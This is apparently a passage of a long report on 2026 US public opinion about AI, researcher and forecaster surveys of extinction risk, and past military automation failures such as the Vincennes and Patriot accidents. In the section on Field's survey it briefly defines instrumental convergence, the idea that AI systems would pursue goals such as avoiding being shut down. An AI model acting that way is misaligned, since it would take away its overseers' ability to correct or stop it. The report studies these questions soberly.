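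Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, grew in 2026. Early in the year, a Politico poll that Draeger describes found that 37 per cent supported a new one in their area, 28 per cent opposed it, and over a third took neither side. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 a month to energy bills. By August, 65 per cent of Americans opposed one in their community, according to a survey of 1,000 adults in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The questions differed, which could explain part of the change but hardly all of it. Concern about AI's environmental impact also grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

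### Experiments on warnings

Comparing dates can only hint at causes. An experiment can do better, because the researcher decides who hears the warning.

Critics have long objected that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Each participant saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate harms or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

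Warnings can raise concern for at least the length of a survey, but the experiments do not show whether the effect lasts. Participants also saw only a few headlines, which is much weaker exposure than months of news. The experiments also do not answer part of the critics' objection. Readers can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and hearings on extinction could still displace hearings on bias.

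Kestin and Soares studied a much stronger intervention. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on his book to about 180 people. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, before the audience asked questions. Attendees could answer an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. The survey included a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

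Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, which overstates the change because each band is 20 points wide. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
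|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since those who had heard them before had less to learn. All four groups also began with similar estimates. But the "experts" who lowered their estimates were only two people, and there were only 15 newcomers.

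The larger problem is that people who attend a talk on why superintelligence would kill everyone are not typical Americans. Before the talk, 93 per cent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt they ought to give the answer the talk argued for. Soares also gave the talk, wrote the book and co-wrote the study. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can move willing listeners a little, but it cannot show how the same hour would affect people who would not have come.

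### Does using AI change people's minds?

Far more Americans have used a chatbot than have read a book about superintelligence, but growing use does not seem to have reassured them. The share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll found that views had become more negative by March 2026 even as use increased. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also reports that chatbot use is growing and views lean negative.

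Individuals who use AI heavily are nonetheless more positive about it than those who do not use it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and found that 34 per cent of heavy users had a negative view of AI and 23 per cent had a positive one. Among non-users, 46 per cent had a negative view and 11 per cent had a positive one. Light users were about as negative as non-users, at 47 per cent.

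These findings fit together if liking AI leads some people to use it a lot, while others use it because they have little choice at work or when they search online. The surveys can't confirm this, since nobody assigned people at random to use chatbots. Age complicates the explanation, because adults under 30 were the most negative age group in the Annenberg survey, at 53 per cent, even though Draeger reports that young people are more likely than Americans in general to use AI regularly.

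### How much AI matters to voters

In AP-NORC's autumn poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down.

None of these answers measures how important voters think AI is compared with other issues. When Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters in November 2025 to name the most important issue in their own words, 41 per cent named the economy, 21 per cent politics and 13 per cent immigration. AI was not among the seven categories that Napolitan reported separately, though climate was, with 2 per cent. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports that in an open-ended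 Pew survey before the midterms, government ethics came second to the economy with 9 per cent, so AI can have been named by at most 9 per cent.

AI ranks higher among voters' concerns when pollsters include it in the list of issues they read out, so it can look marginal or fairly important depending on the question. UA.News reports that a September 2026 Emerson College poll ranked the war with Iran first and AI regulation immediately after immigration and gasoline prices. Even when AI is listed, the economy dominates. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

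In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reported that 58 per cent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and that 61 per cent thought people would keep little or no control over it. Based on those answers, she suggested that such fears might influence the elections.

Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much to voters. In April 2026 only 6 per cent thought that AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 per cent thought inflation would be, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Neither party had majority support on AI policy. In July Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on it. AP-NORC later found that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and that 67 per cent disapproved of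 Trump's handling of it.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and opposition to data centres helped shape some of the key races, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centre construction, by Talking Points Memo's count. Other issues mattered more to voters, but over half called data centres a major factor in the exit polls behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), so the congressional staff had evidently underestimated the subject.

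But people may vote against a data centre for reasons other than AI safety. In the August survey in Talking Points Memo, people explained their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and even this group would include people who were thinking of jobs or chatbots rather than loss of control.

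That survey also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, but the finding doesn't prove it, since some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked were attacking them. Larger issues also influenced the vote. In a poll of about 80,000 voters described in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump.

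The contest closest to AI safety was between two groups of donors. Public First, which Amodei and other safety advocates fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on the other side. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because many of its candidates held safe seats.

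The industry did worse in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency and AI groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. That is more a sign of a bad night for Republicans than of anything to do with AI, especially as both AI groups had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

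Public First and Leading the Future had fought each other more directly in the primaries. In June Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. His defeat led to protests by OpenAI employees, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House.

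Some candidates talked about extinction. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator for Georgia, won easily and on election night spoke of technology magnates who build bunkers while warning that their own AI could wipe out humanity. But according to NDTV Profit, the election debate about AI also covered data centres and wealth inequality, so his victory is weak evidence that voters feared runaway AI. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman said AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, which gives a determined minority a good chance of blocking it.

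## How AI researchers and forecasters rate the risk

Surveys of AI researchers about the danger to humanity began slightly before the public polls. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford, ran one between 2012 and 2014, while Bostrom was working on *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts, a Californian research project led by Katja Grace, has run four more since 2016. In the latest, half the researchers put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10 per cent or more. Critics doubt that such estimates mean much, and some of their objections are hard to answer.

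### The surveys since 2012

Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people with some claim to be AI experts. Philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20 per cent, and technical researchers at about 7 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces their letter to the 100 most-cited people in the field, in which they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". No later survey came close to that level of participation.

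AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues, so it did not have to decide who was an expert. It drew names from two conferences at first, and from five conferences and a journal starting in 2023.

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two | 352 | About 22% | 5% |
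| 2022 | Two | 738 | About 17% | 5% on two questions, 10% on another |
| Autumn 2023 | Six | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on another |
| December 2024 | Six | 1,580 | 10% | 10% on the most general question |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The other 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026. The 2016 response rate assumes that AI Impacts invited 1,634 people, the figure Astral Codex Ten gives.

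In 2016 AI Impacts asked about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave probabilities for five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5 per cent chance. Astral Codex Ten misdescribes this as 5 per cent of experts predicting catastrophe.

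Later surveys added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". By 2023 there were three versions, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One covered this outcome from any future AI advance, one covered only the next 100 years, and one covered only cases where humans cannot control AI. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

In 2023, the median answer to the most general version of the question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to Kestin and Soares. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. By December 2024, the median on the general version was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions,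 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent a chance of at least 25 per cent.

One other survey produced a lower estimate. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts first used, and 373 people answered their question about the long run (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The median chance given for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which notes that the question was worded slightly differently.

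### How the median can be 5 per cent and the mean 16

Newspapers sometimes quote the median and sometimes the mean, so the same survey can seem to support two quite different levels of alarm. Suppose eleven researchers give the following chances of catastrophe, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, **5**, 10, 10, 20, 45, 80

The median is the sixth answer, 5 per cent. The answers add up to 178, so the mean is 178 ÷ 11, or 16.2 per cent. The two most worried people account for 125 of the 178 points. If both had answered 20 per cent instead, the mean would have dropped to 8.5 per cent and the median stayed at 5. Five of the eleven, or 45 per cent, answered 10 per cent or more.

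Both figures are correct. The median describes a fairly typical researcher, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are. But the median can jump when people favour round numbers. If one of the two researchers who answered 5 per cent changes their answer to 10, the median doubles to 10 per cent, while the mean rises only to 16.6.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, probably because of a small shift in answers. The mean rose by only about two points. On one of the 2023 questions, just over half of respondents had already answered 10 per cent or more, so a small shift could have raised the median on the others. The 2024 survey also drew a new and smaller set of respondents. It is decent evidence that concern did not fall after 2023, but weak evidence that it grew much.

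### Optimists who allow for disaster

In 2023, 68 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

Experts are also far more hopeful about AI than the public is. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. This is consistent with the extinction figures, because someone can expect a good result and still see a one-in-ten chance of a terrible one.

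Extinction also does not seem to be researchers' main day-to-day worry. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. Voters show a similar gap between concern and salience. AI Impacts found a similar ordering in 2024 when it asked respondents which scenarios for the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern. Eighty-three per cent chose the spread of false information, 77 per cent the large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and around 70 per cent dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Forty-six per cent chose powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario closest to misalignment.

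Researchers' support for safety research has grown more clearly than their fear of AI. In 2016, 47 per cent of researchers thought the field should give AI safety higher priority, compared with 68 per cent in a later survey published in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 72 per cent wanted more safety research. The 2021 paper defined safety broadly, to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, so a researcher could agree without thinking about AI escaping human control.

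Researchers are divided over whether AI progress should slow down. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Most Americans, by contrast, think AI is moving too fast.

### Superforecasters and the limits of argument

Knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects, as Grace and her colleagues acknowledge about their own respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, therefore brought AI specialists together with superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events) in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts, debated them over several months and could revise them.

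In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 per cent, the figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4 per cent, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

The two groups may disagree because they differ in how far they trust a chain of plausible steps towards an event that has never happened. Missing facts seem a less likely cause, because the debate should then have brought the groups closer. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have occurred, which gives a very low probability of human extinction. AI experts may start from what they think the technology will be able to do. The tournament can't show which approach works better here, because nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction.

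The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a continuing survey of experts, superforecasters and the public about nearer events. In spring 2026 the institute asked them when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. At least in 2026, then, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, so if they still think extinction very unlikely, it can't be because they expect AI to stall.

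The public is gloomier than the experts about AI's effects, but it expected less progress than they did in 71 per cent of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, the public predicted that generative AI would assist with 10 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the experts predicted 18 per cent.

The experts also disagree widely among themselves. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one quarter of the panel gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it a 30 per cent chance.

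### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

People who work on AI safety sometimes suspect that sceptical colleagues have never read the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe). His 111 participants had experience in machine learning and made up about 10 per cent of the people he contacted.

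He asked how well they knew several terms from alignment research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being shut down. Another was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well.

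Respondents who knew AI safety terms worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The sample also included safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about alignment.

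Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about technology. None of the texts clearly changed their minds. In AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as the whole sample, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or slightly higher figures. Ignorance of the arguments probably explains a little of the disagreement among experts, but I would not expect reading them to settle it.

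### The case against the numbers

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence. Many researchers share this doubt. Only 27 per cent of Field's participants thought that existing methods could produce AGI. In October 2026 more than half of the 103 AI researchers in a Cybernews survey still thought that AGI would require a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

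Someone can think that advanced AI requires a breakthrough and still expect that breakthrough soon. AI Impacts' survey respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, whatever methods it might need. Doubts about language models are a stronger reason to expect danger later than to expect no danger.

Other objections concern the surveys themselves. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not answer. The replies show only that about one in twenty of those contacted put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Any broader conclusion depends on assuming that the people who did not reply think roughly like those who did. Scientific American described the 2023 results as too alarming in the headline of its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

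AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that it paid respondents, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so people strongly concerned about the risk can't have dominated the sample. Some of the known biases would have lowered the survey's estimate of the risk. For example, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates but were less likely to respond.

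In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how large the bias could be. He considered a case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others. The 40 per cent or so of respondents who put the risk at 10 per cent or more would then represent about 18 per cent of all researchers.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. In 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2042, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2098, although the two should happen at about the same time. The extinction questions gave steadier results, but in 2023 one of the narrower versions got a higher median than the general version that includes it. YouGov's American respondents were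 similarly inconsistent in April 2023.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a more dramatic effect when they showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk came out nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that somebody who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 per cent than 5. Her reply is a fair answer about the median, but it doesn't show which way of asking produces more accurate estimates.

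The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also covers outcomes short of extinction. Grace concedes that respondents may have had mostly disempowerment in mind, so the survey doesn't support a headline about a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can use physics to estimate the risk of an asteroid strike, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider the estimates personal guesses, which look like measurements once somebody averages them.

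One of AI Impacts' best replies to concerns about non-response also strengthens this objection. People who had hardly considered the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent, which shows that the figure does not depend on activists. But some of them had chosen the option "I can't remember thinking about this", so their answers are weak estimates.

Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough and probably unreliable. She argues that governments are guessing anyway, since a decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on some view of the future. She also points out that the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who worked in AI worried about existential risk.

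Unreliable forecasts can also be too complacent. In 2023 researchers expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Three years later, people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The surveys are good evidence that many researchers refuse to rule out disaster, but poor evidence for any particular probability, such as 5 or 10 per cent.

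### What researchers wrote in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest joint work of the year, gives no collective estimate of the risk. Bengio has final responsibility for it as chair, but according to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor or the governments that supported it. Being listed as a contributor therefore doesn't mean that someone endorses a warning.

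Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate the risks from AI in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a very bad cyberattack might cause. The team also recruited some of the experts through colleagues' nominations and a public sign-up form, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These methods probably attracted people with strong views. Of 14 sectors, the experts rated information and national security as the most exposed.

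Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about the automation of AI research. Twenty of them said this was among the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use, unseen by the public.

In September, after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Christiano wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

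Hinton, who like Bengio had signed the 2023 extinction statement, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. This is a much stronger claim than the 10 per cent median in AI Impacts' survey, which had no time limit and included disempowerment. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Narayanan and Kapoor argue something close to this, but they conclude that governments should ignore such estimates, where Hinton wants governments to be careful.

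Opinion in the wider field does not seem to have shifted as far. In the Cybernews survey, a few weeks after these warnings, just over four in ten researchers gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10 per cent chance, which is within the range that AI Impacts found in 2023. The survey had a small sample and asked a different question, so it could easily have missed a modest change. Thirty-eight per cent named malicious use as the main danger of the next decade. About 40 per cent wanted slower development of the most powerful models and another 16 per cent wanted a temporary halt, which is more support for restraint than AI Impacts found in 2024.

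The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found an even wider spread when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some said too little is known to give a figure.

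## How the armed forces dealt with unsafe automation before 2021

The armed forces had reasons to worry about automation that did not depend on probabilities like these. They had been investigating fatal accidents with automated air defences since the 1980s, and the Pentagon already had a written policy on weapons that choose their own targets when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The accidents had different causes and pointed to different remedies.

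### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and can fire missiles with little human help. Its crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared, seven minutes before it was shot down.

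Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's recollections with the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but several of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. That crewman had probably left his identification equipment trained on the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. Fogarty thought stress explained much of the remaining discrepancy, because people who had already heard that an F-14 was coming misread the numbers in front of them.

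The system's design also contributed. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so officers had to read it from a small numerical display and work out for themselves whether it was rising. Some later analysts also blame the track numbers. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to the number another ship had given it, and 4474 passed to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then asked what 4474 was doing would have been told about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

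### The Patriot clock at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriot interceptor missiles were in the air to stop it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the failure. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traces the failure to a rounding error in the Patriot battery's clock.

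When a Patriot radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and ignored everything outside that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But a binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, because in binary it is 0.000110011001100..., a pattern that never ends. The Patriot's registers held 24 bits and cut off the rest, which made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.00000009537 seconds.

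The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock ticked ten times a second, so it had ticked about 3,600,000 times. Multiplying that by the error per tick gives a total error of 0.3433 seconds, the figure in GAO's table.

| Hours running | Clock ticks | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
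| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A shift of 687 metres in a third of a second implies that the Scud was moving at about 2,000 metres a second, which is faster than the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO quotes elsewhere. At that lower speed the shift would have been about 575 metres. Either shift was enough for the system to lose its target, which happened once the shift reached half the range gate, after about 20 hours.

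The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in SIAM News in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into only some parts of the software, so the computer was comparing readings of different accuracy. If the error had affected every reading equally, it would mostly have cancelled out, because the prediction depends on the interval between two readings.

The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, and did not calculate when the system would stop working. They released corrected software on 16 February and warned users on 21 February about "very long run times", without giving a number of hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Switching the system off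 and on would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds.

Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend against aircraft in Europe and to move after a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft. A fairly ordinary software error became lethal when the Army used the system in conditions its designers had not planned for.

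### Patriots against friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after his instruments warned him that it had locked on to him.

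A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad because they had to cover many such missiles, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had poor communications with other units and about a minute to decide, and they trusted the computer's classification.

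In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked at CNAS, writes that the crew in the F/A-18 case had their system in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby so that it could not fire. When the system reported an incoming missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. She may only have wanted to be prepared, but because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers allowed it to fire.

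In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between units and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It also pointed to the number of opportunities for error, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which could have produced millions of encounters. At an error rate of one in a million, two million encounters would still have led to two mistaken engagements.

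The 2003 shootdowns suggest that automation should have less influence over the decision to fire, although the Vincennes case alone might suggest more, since Aegis had the right data and the crew did not believe it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, argued that a person who supervises a machine that is nearly always correct will be bad at noticing when it is wrong. Adding an operator therefore does not make a weapon safe unless the operator has the time, information and training to question its output.

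### From reading code to testing neural networks

Software safety was already a concern before these accidents, but engineers later examined it much more systematically. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* describes badly defined requirements, tests against inaccurate models and programmes that skipped testing the whole system together. The 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, grades software by how much control it has over a hazard and how much harm a failure could do. If software acts on its own and a failure could kill people, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. For software that only informs a person about a lesser hazard, safety testing may be enough.

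The strictest grade is based on the assumption that an engineer can tell what code will do by reading it. This was true of the Patriot's code, in which GAO's auditors found the machine instructions that caused the error. They checked the correction by doing the calculations themselves.

This procedure fails in several places when applied to a trained neural network, such as the one in the artillery targeting aid that marks rocket launchers in drone video. The aid uses machine learning because nobody can write a complete specification of what a launcher looks like in every light and season. The rule that the network has learned is also not written in any line of code, so an engineer could find the code flawless even if the network detects camouflage netting instead of launchers.

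Engineers also check conventional software by making sure their tests run every branch of it. In a simple neural network, every picture passes through the same calculations, so a test with one picture can run all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network handles other pictures. Repairs are also harder to check. The Army could replace one conversion in the Patriot's software, but retraining a network on pictures of snow changes many parameters at once and may make it worse at recognising launchers in sand.

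Testers can still measure how often a network fails. The strictest safety integrity level requires a failure rate below one in 10,000, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. This is expensive but often possible. However, the result applies only to conditions like those of the tests, and the Patriot at Dhahran failed because conditions had changed.

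### Directive 3000.09

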